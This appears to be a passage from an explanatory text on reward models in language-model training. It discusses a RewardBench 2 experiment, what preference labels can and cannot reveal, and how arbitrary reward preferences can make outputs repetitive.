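One experiment in *RewardBench 2*, which used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, offers some support. The reward models built on a matching model and trained on similar prompts led to about equally good results across most of the range, even though their benchmark scores ran from 49.8 to 68.5. Small errors in the reward may therefore matter less than a reward model's benchmark score suggests. However, the nine tasks used to measure the results may not depend on the distinctions that the weaker reward models missed.

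Labels cannot show whether the answers are equally good. A log-odds difference of 0.05 could mean that one answer is very slightly clearer, or that 2.5% of labellers noticed a dangerous error in the other, such as a wrong drug dose, while everyone else guessed. Both would give the better answer 51.2% of the labels, but only the slight difference in clarity is safe to ignore.

Strong preferences between equally good answers can also make a language model repetitive. In the previous section's example, a reward difference of 0.5 made one answer 148 times as common as the other. Repetition does no harm when people ask for one colour of the rainbow and nearly always get "red", but if thousands of students ask for an essay topic, a similarly arbitrary preference in the reward model could lead most of them to get the same suggestion.
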